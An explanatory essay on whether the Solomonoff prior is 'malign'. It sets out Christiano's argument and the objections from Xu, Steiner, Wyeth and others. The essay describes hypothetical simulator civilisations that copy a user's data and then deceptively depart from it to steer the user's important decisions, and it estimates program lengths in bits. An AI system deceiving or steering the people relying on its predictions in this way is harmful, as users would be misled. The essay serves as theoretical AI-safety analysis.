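# Is the Solomonoff Prior Malign? The Standard Argument and the Objections to It

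## What is the Solomonoff prior, and what would make it malign?

The Solomonoff prior is an idealised rule for predicting data. It assigns a probability to every finite string of zeros and ones, and it favours strings that a short computer program can produce. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, published the idea in 1964 as a general way to decide how much to believe a hypothesis before seeing any evidence. Nobody can compute its values exactly, so it has served mostly as a theoretical standard for what a reasoner with unlimited computing power might do.

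In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that some short programs describe whole universes, some of which may contain intelligent beings. If those beings worked out that someone elsewhere was making decisions using the Solomonoff prior, they would have a motive to tamper with its predictions. In this debate, a prior is malign when agents inside its programs hold enough of its weight to steer predictions towards their own ends. People have defended and criticised Christiano's argument ever since, mostly in forum posts and comments.

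### Programs and their lengths

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts from before seeing the evidence. How to choose these probabilities is an old problem. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the usual Bayesian view is that rationality requires the probabilities to be coherent but leaves the starting point open. Solomonoff went further and wanted the starting probability of some data to depend on how easily a computer could generate them.

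To make that precise he needed a reference computer. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a single algorithm. It takes a string of bits as input and either halts with an output or runs forever. A universal Turing machine can emulate every other Turing machine. Its input begins with a code for the machine to emulate, and the rest is that machine's own input. A program here is an input string for the universal machine. The description length of some data (also known as their Kolmogorov complexity) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs them. A million zeros have a short description length because a two-line loop prints them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself.

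Now suppose someone feeds the universal machine random bits, tossing a fair coin for each one. The probability of a string, in the definition that Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, gives, is the chance that the machine's output will begin with that string. Any particular program p of length ℓ(p) turns up with chance 2^(−ℓ(p)), so the probability of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

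Two technical conditions keep the total from exceeding 1. The machine writes its output in one direction and cannot revise it, and the sum includes a program only if no shorter initial piece of it already produces x. Without the second condition, the sum would count the same program again for every string of irrelevant bits that could be added to its end. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that the formula gives a string more probability for having shorter programs and for having more of them. Since each extra bit halves a program's contribution, the shortest programs tend to account for most of the total.

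Levin, who made Solomonoff's idea rigorous, defined the prior differently, as a weighted mixture of all priors of a suitable kind. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter note in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) that the mixture and the random-program version agree up to a multiplicative constant. The mixture is more useful in the debate about malignity because it lets us treat each program as a weighted hypothesis about where the data come from.

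### Prediction, and odds in bits

The user of the prior, meaning whoever consults it in order to decide something, predicts by comparing continuations. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, takes the data 0101 as an example. The next bit will make this either 01010 or 01011, so the user looks up the probability of both strings and divides each by their sum. (The two probabilities add up to less than 1, because programs that never print 0101 hold weight too. Dividing by the sum sets those programs aside and rescales the two figures so that they total 1.)

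Suppose an 8-bit program prints 01 repeatedly, and a 12-bit program prints 0101 and then ones forever. If these were the only programs, 01010 would have probability 2^(−8) and 01011 would have probability 2^(−12). The first is 16 times as likely, so after seeing 0101, the user would assign a probability of about 94 percent to the next bit being 0.

Each observation eliminates the programs that predicted it wrongly and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. If two programs fit all the data so far, the odds therefore favour the shorter by 2^d to 1, where d is the difference between their lengths in bits, however much data the user has seen. A difference of 10 bits gives odds of 1,024 to 1, and 20 bits gives about a million to one. If a hypothesis gives probabilities instead of definite bits, its weight is also multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened. Leaving a fair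 coin toss open therefore halves its weight, as would adding one bit to the program to specify the result.

People in this debate often convert between bits and ordinary probabilities. In a comment on *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, a critique of his original post, Christiano imagines a civilisation with only a 1 percent probability of trying to influence the prior. He counts this as a penalty of about 7 bits, since 1 percent is close to 1 in 128, or 1/2^7.

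A perfect record of prediction therefore isn't enough to distinguish an honest program, which predicts the user's data by modelling the user's own world without anyone interfering, from a program whose inhabitants, the simulators, deliberately reproduce the same data. Suppose the simulators copy everything the user has seen until an important decision, then output a 1 where the honest program outputs a 0. If their program is 10 bits shorter than the honest one, and no third program matters, the user will give odds of about a thousand to one in favor of the simulators' bit. If it is 10 bits longer, they shift the user's prediction by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and hardly anyone would call the prior malign for that. Solomonoff proved that the prior's total expected error is finite whenever a computable process generates the data. This limits how often the simulators can mislead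 the user, but doesn't rule it out on any particular occasion.

### Running time, choice of machine, uncomputability

The formula weights programs only by their length, so a program that runs for longer than the age of the universe counts as much as one of the same length that finishes in a millisecond. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the prior therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which does not match what people ordinarily mean by simplicity. Xu gives the example of predicting what a person will type next. A program might simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from the beginning of time. The last is by far the largest computation, yet it may well have the shortest program, because the initial conditions of the universe are probably simpler to write down than the present state of the Earth.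 A program that runs a universe for an enormous round number of steps can also be shorter than one that stops it after a smaller but irregular number, so stopping a universe before intelligent life has had time to appear does not make the program shorter.

Program lengths also depend on the reference machine. Neth contrasts a "natural" universal machine, on which an endless run of zeros is simpler than ten zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine, on which the second sequence is simpler. After seeing ten zeros, someone using the natural machine expects another zero, while someone using the gruesome machine expects a one.

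The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so changing the machine alters a string's description length by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. Xu illustrates this with a dialect of Python in which the programmer must type every letter ten times. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, and the rule does not apply to quoted text. The programmer can therefore type exec once with repeated letters and write everything else in ordinary Python inside the quotes, which makes a program only a few dozen characters longer instead of about ten times longer.

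The constant in the theorem can be arbitrarily large, and Sterkenburg sees no principled way to single out a most natural machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls the choice a big open question with no answer in sight. Solomonoff himself spent years looking for an objective machine before he accepted the choice as subjective, a way of building in what one already knows. The order of the choices also matters, as Sterkenburg explains in the 2026 chapter. If two machines are fixed first, their complexities per bit of data converge as the data grow, but if the data are fixed first, machines can be chosen to make the two complexities differ by any amount. The dispute about simulators is of the second kind, because it concerns whether one particular program is shorter than another, perhaps by tens or hundreds of bits, on whatever machine the user has chosen. The theorem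 cannot settle that because its constant is unspecified.

Finally, no algorithm computes M(x). One can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever a program p prints x. The running total never falls and converges to M(x), but one can never tell how far off it is, because a short program that has printed nothing for a billion years may still print x. Predictions are even harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such totals, and the ratio can move in either direction as both totals rise. Sterkenburg proves that predictions cannot be approximated even from one side. The user in Christiano's argument is therefore an idealised one who has the true values, or something close to them.

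### Bridge rules

The prior deals in strings of bits, whereas the user lives in a world. Somebody has to decide how to encode that world as bits, and Neth observes that the predictions will depend on this decision too. Each hypothesis then has the reverse problem. Suppose a program simulates the user's universe down to the last particle. It has not yet predicted anything. The program also has to specify which events in that universe are the bits the user will see: the readings of this camera, on this planet, from this moment on, in this file format. That part of the hypothesis is the bridge rule, and its bits add to the length of the program like any others:

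length of an honest program ≈ bits for the laws and initial state + bits for the bridge rule.

The laws of physics may take up little of the program's length. In the typing example, Xu expects the instruction that picks out one person's keystrokes to be very complicated. In the same comment thread, Christiano illustrates this difficulty with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. If the user's physics were the Game of Life, a dataset on somebody's hard drive would be an arbitrary-looking pattern of cells moving across the grid, and a program that read it off would need a lot of code beyond the rules of the game.

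A program that contains simulators must also specify an output channel, the place to read from. Unlike an ordinary camera, simulators can look for a location that takes few bits to specify and write the user's data there. In a review posted beneath Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argues that malign hypotheses have an advantage because they need fewer bits for the bridge rule. She attributes the need for such rules to "cartesianism", in which hypotheses refer directly to the reasoner's own observations and actions. But simulators also add to the program's length in other ways, so being able to choose the channel does not by itself make their program shorter.

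### Two claims under one word

Calling the prior malign invites confusion between two claims. The first is that simulators hold much of the prior's weight once the user has taken the available data into account. The second is that giving them this weight is a mistake. People often argue for one and think they have established both.

One could agree that the prior assigns a high probability to the simulation hypothesis, the claim that a user's observations come from a simulation run by other agents, but deny that this is a mistake. If a great many civilisations simulate people in the user's position, a high probability might be the correct response to the evidence. The user would then have to decide how to act on it, and repairing the prior would mean discarding a true belief. If the high probability is an error, the obvious response is to try to repair the prior.

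In her review, Kosoy objects to Xu's suggestion that the trouble comes from the strangeness of the Solomonoff prior. She blames cartesianism, and expects the same trouble for any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple hypotheses and thinks in the cartesian way. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, blames the prior itself. Whatever makes inferences about our universe is presumably part of it, yet nothing in Solomonoff's formula favours hypotheses in which some agent or machine carries out the calculation. Wyeth calls this a "mistake" (the quotation marks are in the original) and thinks it makes the malign prior argument more credible, but has many reservations about the further step of concluding that simulators actually get the weight.

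Both claims have been under debate since the beginning. Christiano's 2016 post was titled "What does the universal prior actually look like?". Vlad Mikulik published a clarification of it in July 2018, and in October 2020 Xu published an essay that sets out the argument and lists objections and replies. Xu's essay has the highest score of the posts on the *Malign Prior Arguments* page of LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place. Charlie Steiner conceded in the title of an August 2022 post that the prior is malign, but added that this was not a big deal. In August 2024 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reopened the debate with *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*. That November, Matolcsi (2024) argued in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the conclusion depends little on the Solomonoff prior and that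 a more general argument could replace the standard one. Wyeth changed position in April 2025 and began to take Christiano seriously.

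## How does the standard argument run?

In his 2016 post, Christiano begins by supposing that someone builds a camera for an AI, records a long sequence of bits from it, and uses the Solomonoff prior to predict the next bits, because a decision with large economic consequences depends on the prediction. Nothing in fundamental physics singles out a camera, so a program that predicts the bits by simulating physics also needs a long bridge rule to pick out the camera's output. Christiano expects the whole program to be far shorter than anything existing compression methods could produce, but long enough that some stranger program might be even shorter.

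Xu's dialect of Python, in which the programmer must type every letter ten times, illustrates how that could happen. Suppose its designers had also made it secure, so that no code written directly in the dialect could delete a file. The shortest program for almost any task would still use exec to run ordinary Python, which can delete files, so the precaution would be nearly worthless. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* draws the general lesson that when a language gives access to another way of computing, the shortest programs tend to use it and inherit its properties, whether or not anyone wanted them.

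A universe with intelligent life in it could play the part of exec. To predict what a person will type next, a program might simulate the person, the Earth or our whole universe, but Xu adds a fourth candidate: run a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and output what they record. If that universe has simpler laws than ours, the detour might save bits. The analogy only shows that this is possible. The exec command always runs whatever is in the quotation marks, whereas the inhabitants of another universe would have to evolve, learn about the user and decide to supply the data. The standard argument is that some of them would:

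1. Some very short programs run universes with simple laws, and life evolves in some of these universes.
2. Some of that life gains control of much of its universe.
3. It works out that a short program could generate its universe, so that its own behaviour affects the Solomonoff prior.
4. It finds output channels that take few bits to describe and that it can control.
5. It looks for users who consult the prior to make important decisions.
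6. It outputs such a user's past data correctly, and then a continuation that it prefers.
7. The programs in which all this happens keep enough weight, compared with honest programs, to change the user's prediction.

Wyeth calls the user's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria, which is a handy way to keep them apart.

The first six premises need to be true of only one suitable universe, which must be simple compared with the other programs that predict the user's data equally well. Xu therefore describes the argument as closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all universes. If only one simple universe in a thousand satisfies a premise, the simulators' programs lose a factor of a thousand in weight, or about 10 bits. These losses add up across premises, and a total of 50 or 100 bits could easily decide whether the simulators' programs outweigh the others.

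### Life from a short program

Christiano thinks that a Turing machine with only two to four states can probably run a physics rich enough for life. A machine's states are the internal settings that, together with the symbol it is reading, determine its next move. Christiano expects much the same of cellular automata, which are grid systems such as the Game of Life. Xu points out that the Game of Life has very simple rules and very rich behaviour, and that evolution is a simple enough pattern to appear in many universes.

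Nobody has seen intelligent life arise in such a system. The best evidence for the first premise is our own universe, which seems to have fairly simple laws and produced people. That is only one case, and we could not have observed a universe that failed to produce observers. Still, the prior includes every program, so it would be surprising if no other simple universe did the same. Xu guesses that the laws, the starting state and the instruction for reading the output would total between 10 and 1,000 bytes.

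The second premise relies on the prior not penalizing running time, so that life has as long as it needs to spread. Xu appeals to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to want the same means, such as resources and security. If so, most inhabitants would have a reason to expand, whatever their final goals.

Christiano argues that it is much easier to put a lower bound on the chance of something than to predict it, so he does not try to forecast what any particular civilisation will do. If a civilisation like ours has a plausible motive for doing something, there is a non-negligible chance that it will, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance means a penalty of only about 10 bits.

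### Discovering the program

To explain how simulators might come to believe that the user exists, Christiano later told the story from their side. A civilisation spreads through its universe, lasts for a very long time and works out all the laws of its physics. It finds that a Turing machine with 22 states would reproduce those laws. Turing machines aren't part of its tradition, and it sees nothing profound about them. But it has simulated enormous numbers of other civilisations and knows that perhaps one in a million of them uses something equivalent to Turing machines to define a universal prior.

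The civilisation's own physics therefore has a suspiciously short description in a language that somebody else might use for prediction. Christiano calls this a clue but not a decisive one, since other simple structures could give rise to the same physics. The civilisation can at least infer that some versions of the prior, somewhere, give its universe a lot of weight.

The civilisation also needs a motive. Someone who controls the prior's predictions controls the decisions based on them, and those decisions may concern resources in the user's universe. Xu's example is a user who asks the prior which program to write and run next. Simulators who could influence the answer might get the user to write a program that serves the simulators' values, or even one that brings them into existence in the user's universe.

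The simulators' actions determine what their program outputs, and the user's prediction depends on that mathematical fact. But their actions don't cause the prediction. The argument is about the true values of the prior, and a user who consults those doesn't run the simulators' program and is at most reasoning about their universe. Decision theorists dispute whether a rational agent should act for the sake of such a dependence. Christiano concedes that if few civilisations would, the simulators' programs lose weight accordingly, and that if none would, the whole argument breaks down. He thinks the argument is most robust when the user simulates the early history of some civilisations to find out whether they commit themselves to tampering. In that case, the commitment affects the prediction by ordinary cause and effect.

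This is a bigger concession than the tone of the original post would suggest, because there the motive looks like a simple wish for more resources. On the other hand, the simulators could act on a fairly weak motive, since they can keep the cost down by acting only with some small probability. Suppose their programs would outweigh the honest ones by 1,000 to 1 if they were certain to act. If they toss a coin first, the odds fall to 500 to 1, and their share of the weight goes from 99.9 percent to 99.8 percent. They have halved the expected cost and given up almost none of their influence. (Whether they can afford the necessary simulations at all is a separate problem.)

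### Finding an output channel

Xu gives an example of an output channel that people could control. One program in the prior runs our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. By moving iron, we could make this program output anything we liked. This would give us little influence over the prior, because the program has to specify the Moon, iron, a volume and a date, which makes it long and gives it very little weight.

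Simulators would look for an output channel with a shorter description. In the Game of Life they might use one cell sampled at regular intervals, or whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. Cells that were alive at the start are easier to specify than others, and reporting a cell's value takes fewer bits than reporting its opposite. For a universe more like ours, Christiano suggests the highest-energy events or the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter. The simulators don't have to choose one channel, because each channel belongs to a different program and they live in all of those programs at once. They can write the same message to many channels and leave the rest of their universe alone.

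The simulators would never find out whether their plan had worked, and one critic thought this ruined it. The machine writes its output to a tape that nothing inside their universe can read, and for every program that writes a 1 under some condition, an equally short one writes a 0. So the simulators cannot know what effect their actions have on the output.

Christiano answers that this uncertainty weakens the simulators much less than it seems to. The honest program also has a mirror image, which outputs the camera's data with every bit flipped, so the symmetry halves the weight on both sides and leaves the odds unchanged. A wrong guess about the encoding also can't push the user's predictions in the opposite direction from the one the simulators intend. Suppose they want the user's past data to continue with a 1, but the program flips their signals. The whole output will then be flipped,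 including the past data, so it won't match what the user has already seen and will drop out of the calculation. Only the programs in which the simulators guessed right will remain, so the simulators lose some weight by not knowing the channel but still control the rest. The reply seems right to me about the symmetry, though it leaves open how much weight is lost to wrong guesses.

The simplest channels may also be out of the simulators' reach. The shortest way to read a cell in the Game of Life is to start at step zero, long before any life could have evolved to control it. In our own universe, most places that are easy to specify are probably too far away for a signal from Earth to reach. But Christiano points out that an honest program has the same difficulty. A camera is also built late in its universe's history, in a place that is hard to specify, and a program that starts reading at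 step zero won't output its data. Both programs must therefore specify when to start. They can do this in few bits with a very large round number, or with an instruction to start when a short pattern that is unlikely to occur naturally first appears at a certain spot. The second method would let the simulators take as long as they liked to prepare.

This reply defeats the claim that early channels rule simulators out, but it doesn't show that they have an advantage. In 2018 a critic asked Christiano where the simulators' advantage comes from if awkward channels burden both sides and the channel accounts for nearly all the length of the honest program. Christiano named three sources. The simulators can pick the least awkward channel available, while whoever built the camera was not thinking about channels at all. They can favour users whose version of the prior favours the simulators. And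 they can concentrate on important decisions without their program having to define "important".

A similar objection is that the simulators may be too slow. If a program reads a cell at every tick of the clock, they can't work out what a distant camera will record quickly enough to keep up. People have built a working copy of Minecraft inside Minecraft, for example, but the inner game runs more slowly than the outer one. The reply is that the simulators can do the calculation first, store the result and broadcast it later, so only the broadcast has to be fast. Xu grants that even this may be impossible, since the physics of a universe may not allow anyone to set a cell to an arbitrary value at every tick. The simulators would then use the simplest channel they could control. Reading every millionth tick takes only a few more bits to specify than reading every tick, so the objection weakens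 the argument only a little, unless the simulators' physics rules out the slower channels as well.

### Choosing which users to serve

No method of prediction is better than the others on every possible sequence of data. Xu takes this from the no free lunch theorem, a result about averages over all possible problems, and infers that simulators cannot gain weight everywhere. They don't need to, because they have nothing to gain from a universe without life, a user who never consults the prior, or a user whose reference machine makes the simulators' universe very long to describe. They can predict wrongly in all these cases without losing anything they care about.

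In a passage that nostalgebraist quotes, Christiano describes the simulators searching the universes they care about for "spots" where someone uses the prior to make important decisions. They give a spot more weight if the decision matters more to them, and if the user's version of the prior puts more weight on the simulators' universe and channel. They then pick a spot at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and output the bits they expect the user there to observe.

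The influence update is the weight that simulators' programs gain when the simulators serve only the users worth influencing. Suppose a civilisation could serve any of 2^40 users, all with different data. If it divides its efforts equally among them, each user's data get 2^(−40) of its weight. If it serves only the 32 users worth influencing, each gets 1/32, or 2^(−5). The simulators' programs gain 35 bits for those 32 users and lose all their weight for everyone else. This requires no new evidence, because the simulators are only redistributing their weight.

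In practice, the gain might be 30 to 40 bits. Xu suggests that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that strongly favours a given civilisation. Ignoring the other universes multiplies the weight available for these by a million to a billion, which is a gain of 20 to 30 bits. Perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, which adds another 10 bits.

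These figures are guesses. Xu is unsure of the first and calculates neither. Both are also counts of universes or decisions, but the argument depends on their weight in the prior. To illustrate how rare the strings worth influencing might be, Christiano has used one in a quadrillion, which would bring the gain to about 50 bits. The mechanism is sound if the simulators can identify the right users, but nobody has a good estimate of the size of the gain.

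There may also be no users to find. If everyone who understands the prior concludes that it is malign, nobody will rely on it, and simulators will have no reason to tamper with it. Xu replies that some civilisations might fail to notice the danger, or might start using a close approximation as soon as they discovered the idea. That would make tampering worthwhile again, but only if the simulators think such users are common enough to justify the search. More fundamentally, nostalgebraist questions whether simulators who can't compute the prior could recognise its users or reason about them at all.

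### Copying the data, then departing from it

Once the simulators have chosen a user, they copy the user's data until the decision comes, and then output whatever continuation suits them. Christiano expects some civilisations to go on predicting honestly forever, but he thinks most would have some agenda and would depart from the truth at some point to serve it. They can't do so often, because if the user then observes what really happens, that one false prediction eliminates the program and the simulators lose the weight they have built up.

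Some programs that predict correctly and then turn malign are longer than programs that keep predicting correctly, and many people's first reaction is that all of them must be. A malign program seems to need everything in the honest program, plus an instruction to change course. An honest program with the added line "at bit 734,512, output the opposite" is longer in this way. Picking out one position among a million takes about 20 bits, so the altered program has at most about a millionth of the original's weight, and the user can ignore it.

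The simulators' program is something like "run this cellular automaton, and from step T₀ output the value of cell X every T steps." It contains no such line, and it specifies neither the user's world nor the moment of betrayal. Both follow from what the inhabitants decide to do, and running the program produces the inhabitants. Christiano compares the objection to arguing that the shortest program for the universe must be longer than the shortest program for the Earth in 1997, because simulating the universe requires simulating the Earth in 1997. That argument is obviously wrong, since a short program can produce something that would take a very long description by itself. The commenter who had raised the objection withdrew it after rereading the post.

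The simulators' program specifies only the laws under which scheming agents evolve, which answers the objection that such an agent is complicated to specify. This doesn't show that the program is shorter than the honest one, which also gets its planets and people from simple laws without having to describe them. The comparison depends on what each program must add to its laws to output the right data.

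Another critic doubted that the simulators would want to depart from the data. If they think they exist because their output matches some stream of observations, they would expect a false prediction to end their existence, and most would rather keep matching the data. Christiano answers that their existence doesn't depend on the user. A user who rules out their program only removes it from a calculation about the prior. Simulators who disagreed with him might still refuse, but if even a minority of civilisations shared his view, the refusals would reduce the simulators' weight in the prior by only a few bits.

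### Keeping enough weight

Everything so far could be true while the simulators had no noticeable effect, if their programs began with too little weight. Christiano's reason for thinking otherwise comes down to a comparison of two fractions. Let f be the share of the prior's weight that belongs to programs whose simulators follow the plan. Let g be the share of the honest programs' predictions that concerns users worth influencing. If the simulators predict just as the honest programs would, but leave out all the other users, they concentrate their weight by a factor of 1/g. For any user whom they do serve,

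simulators' weight ÷ honest programs' weight ≈ f/g.

The simulators dominate the prior for the users who matter whenever f is greater than g. Their share of the prior as a whole can be tiny, as long as those users are even rarer.

Christiano guesses that f is more than one in a million, or perhaps one in a billion, once we set aside the programs that do nothing interesting. This is a penalty of 20 to 30 bits for the simulators. If we use Xu's figures as a stand-in for g, the influence update adds back 30 to 40 bits. The most favourable pairing gives the simulators odds of a million to one, and the least favourable gives them even odds. These odds are unreliable because the two sets of guesses had different purposes and do not measure quite the same things. If important users made up one part in a thousand of the honest predictions, and f were one in a million, the odds would favour the honest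 programs by a thousand to one.

Christiano also argues that more data should help the simulators on average. Suppose we score a predictor by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the important users' data follow some distribution q, no predictor can score higher on average across those users than one that uses q, and the simulators are trying to reproduce q. Their weight relative to any rival should therefore rise on average until they depart from the data. This assumes that they know q very well. It is also a claim about an average, so a particular user's data may favour an honest program.

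If many civilisations run such simulations, their efforts might cancel out, since about as many should want the user to predict a 1 as a 0, and those who foresee this may decide not to try. Xu answers that weight falls so steeply with program length that the simplest civilisation may hold most of it for any given version of the prior, and that its rivals may care about different decisions. Even a hundred equally matched civilisations could each act with a probability of 1 percent and win a hundredth of the resources in expectation. Xu thinks they might keep to such an arrangement, or strike bargains without communicating, by predicting one another's choices. Christiano also expects such bargains, but acknowledges that few people share his confidence.

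He has a better reply that doesn't depend on cooperation. As long as honest programs control the prediction, a civilisation that tampers with it gains a great deal of influence. It gains little only when other simulators already hold most of the weight. So competition may limit how many civilisations tamper, but it can't explain why none would, unless tampering takes more resources than even the first would spend. And if the rivals did cancel out exactly, the user would be no better off. Where the honest program was nearly certain of a 1, half the simulators would output a 1 and half a 0, so the user would get a probability of about 50 percent. The prior would not strictly be malign, because nobody would have steered the prediction, but it would be useless for that decision.

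A more serious competitor is a program that makes the influence update without simulators, by directly specifying the data of people who use this prior to make important decisions and then predicting that data honestly. Christiano replies that such a program must describe the prior, including its reference machine, and that even a simple machine takes more bits to describe in its own language than the simplest universes do. The simulators' program needs no such description, because the inhabitants of the universe it runs work out the details themselves. His critic thought the idea of an important user was simple enough to program directly, and that getting a civilisation to arrive at that idea, guess a channel and act on the guess would take just as many bits.

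## Is a program with simulators really shorter than one without?

Who controls the prediction depends on the relative lengths of two programs. The program without simulators specifies the laws and starting state of the user's universe and a bridge rule, which consists of a rule for reading bits off events in that universe and a pointer that picks out this user's observations from everyone else's. The program with simulators specifies the laws and starting state of the simulators' universe, an output channel, and a code that selects this user's data from everything the simulators write.

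One review posted beneath *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* complained that nobody had done this calculation, asked for at least an attempt at numbers, and compared the problem to counting pigeons and pigeonholes. Fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, so only a limited number of short programs can contain simulators. Slightly longer programs may contain a vast number of users. Each civilisation of simulators has a fixed amount of weight to share among the users it wants to reach, so if there are too many users, each one gets too little to matter. Charlie Steiner had the same worry, tried the calculation in the 2022 post, and concluded with about 85 percent confidence that the prior is malign.

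### Xu's estimate in bytes

Xu had already estimated the length of the program with simulators, using the Game of Life as their universe. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have produced versions of the game in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu counts the 6-byte version as 4 bytes, because a friend who wrote the 96-byte version thought the 6-byte one held only about 4 bytes of information. A starting pattern in an 8 by 8 box takes 64 bits, or 8 bytes. An instruction to read a certain cell at long regular intervals takes perhaps 2 more. The total is 14 bytes, which Xu rounds to "maybe 16" and then widens to a range of 10 to 1,000.

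The starting pattern is the least certain part of the estimate. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 patterns of that size, and the estimate needs at least one of them to grow into intelligent life. As evidence, Xu notes that ten live cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, and twelve for one that copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the game. Neither pattern is close to intelligence, and Xu disclaims any expertise. If intelligent life needed a 100 by 100 box with no shorter description, the pattern alone would take 1,250 bytes, which is above the top of the range.

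Xu's use of the smallest version of the game is also generous. Xu uses it because simulators can concentrate on users whose reference machine gives the simulators' universe a short program. But going from 32 bytes to 4 saves 224 bits, and the influence update allows only 20 to 30 bits for the rarity of users with a favourable machine. Users with a machine that favourable might be much rarer than one in a billion.

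Xu then compares the 16 bytes with the information in the user's data, which show that someone is using the Solomonoff prior, on a particular universal machine, to make an important decision. Few universes contain observers, few observers invent the prior, and few of their decisions are important, so Xu guesses that the data hold at least a megabyte of information, but admits that this reasoning may be backwards. Specifying the simulators' universe would take only a tiny part of that megabyte, and the remaining million or so bytes could specify further properties that make its inhabitants want to influence this decision.

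A reader objected that this compares the wrong things, since the simulators' program has to be shorter than the honest program, not the raw data. Xu answered that the megabyte was meant as the data's description length. But if the shortest program for the data is a megabyte long, the simulators' program must be at least that long too. So Xu's figures make it plausible that simulators fit easily inside the programs that survive the evidence, but we can't tell from them whether programs with simulators are shorter than honest ones.

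### Steiner's estimate in bits

Steiner's data are everything a person perceives in 80 years, which is about 10^16 bits at ten million bits per second. A program that described the Earth directly would not compress them, because the Earth has about 10^51 electrons and writing down their states would take about 10^51 bits. As in Xu's typing example, the universe as a whole takes fewer bits to describe, and Steiner allows a few hundred bits for it.

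This sounds paradoxical. One reader of Xu's essay objected that the laws of physics are reversible, so one could run the Earth's present state backwards and recover the universe's beginning. Another suspected a conflict with the conservation of information in quantum mechanics. Xu replied by restating the claim: the simplest way to specify the Earth is to specify the universe's initial conditions, its laws, and the Earth's location, with the complexity in the location.

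For the same reason, Steiner's honest program doesn't list the observer's memories. Steiner treats the observer as a computer with complicated memories but a simple design, which takes at most a few thousand bits to describe. The program produces the memories by running the universe, so it also needs only a pointer to one of the computers of that design. If there are N of them with different memories, the pointer takes about log₂ N bits.

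N could be very large. A commenter on Steiner's post put the observable universe at about 10^185 Planck volumes, the smallest volumes physicists usually consider, and its age at about 10^62 Planck times. Specifying a place would then take about 615 bits, and specifying a moment about 206. Steiner replied that this works for a classical universe, but that in a quantum universe the pointer must also specify which branch of the wavefunction the observer is on. Someone listening to a Geiger counter at one random bit per second would receive 10^8 bits in a little over three years, and those bits would differ from branch to branch. Steiner uses 10^8 bits as a rough figure for the pointer's length.

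The simulators in this account live in a universe with unlimited computing power (Steiner also gives a way for them to handle users who own an oracle). They write a great many messages at conspicuous places in their universe. Each message contains a start code, then some user's past data, then the continuation the simulators want. A program that contains one of these start codes outputs whatever follows that code in the message. The simulators can give shorter codes to the users they care about most, and if n users matter equally to them, each code takes about log₂ n bits.

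The commenter who supplied the Planck figures also doubted that a universe with so much computing power could have a short description. Steiner answered with a program that runs every Turing machine by running one step of the first, then one step each of the first two, then of the first three, and so on. The program is short, but every computation eventually takes place inside it. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that inhabitants would need to access the computing power before their channel is read, which a short program doesn't guarantee.

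### Two totals

Round numbers that fit Steiner's ranges are 500 bits for each universe and 2,000 bits each for the reading rule and the channel. The simulators' code must select the user's universe as well as the user, and selecting the universe takes roughly as many bits as describing it.

| Bits needed for | Honest program | Simulators, one user in the universe | Simulators, every observer a user |
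|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the program's universe | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Reading rule or output channel | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Selecting the user's universe | none | 500 | 500 |
| Selecting the user within it | 100,000,000 | about 0 | 100,000,000 |
| Total | 100,002,500 | about 3,000 | 100,003,000 |

If only one observer in the universe ever consults the prior, the simulators' program is almost a hundred million bits shorter than the honest program. If every observer does, it is 500 bits longer, and the honest program outweighs it by 2^500 to 1. The simulators are the same in both columns. The results differ because their program saves bits only by ignoring observers who don't use the prior, and the last column has no such observers.

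Write A for the length of the simulators' laws and starting state, C for their channel, R for the honest reading rule, N for the number of observers and n for the number of users the simulators want to reach. Then

simulators' length − honest length ≈ A + (C − R) − log₂(N/n).

The length of the laws of the user's universe cancels out of the comparison. The honest program needs those laws to run the universe, and the simulators' program needs about as many bits to select it, although Steiner allows for a constant that depends on what goes on in other universes. This answers half of the pigeonhole objection. Complicated universes far outnumber simple ones, but a complicated universe makes the honest program longer too. The objection still applies to the number of users within each universe, because a large number counts against only the simulators.

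### How rare must users be?

In the worked case, the programs with and without simulators are equally long when log₂(N/n) is 500, which means that about one observer in 3 × 10^150 consults the prior. Even if only one in a trillion did, the simulators would save just 40 bits, and the program with them would still be 460 bits longer.

The required rarity is harder to reach than Steiner's pointer of 10^8 bits suggests. The pointer is long mainly because quantum events have split the observer's history into an enormous number of branches, but they have split the users' histories too. A user who has listened to a Geiger counter for three years has 10^8 random bits in the data, which any program for the data must reproduce. Fewer than one string in 2^k has a program k bits shorter than the string. So for almost all such users, no program of 3,000 bits outputs the data, with or without simulators.

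The middle column of the table therefore requires both that our branch has a single user and that almost no other branch has any. Consulting the prior would then be a quantum accident with a probability of about 2^(−100,000,000). If most branches have users, the simulators can save only the bits that distinguish users from other observers on the same branch. That is about 66 bits if a branch has 10^20 observers and one of them is a user. Adding 40 bits for the influence update, the top of its range, gives 106 bits, which is still much less than the 500 bits for the simulators' laws.

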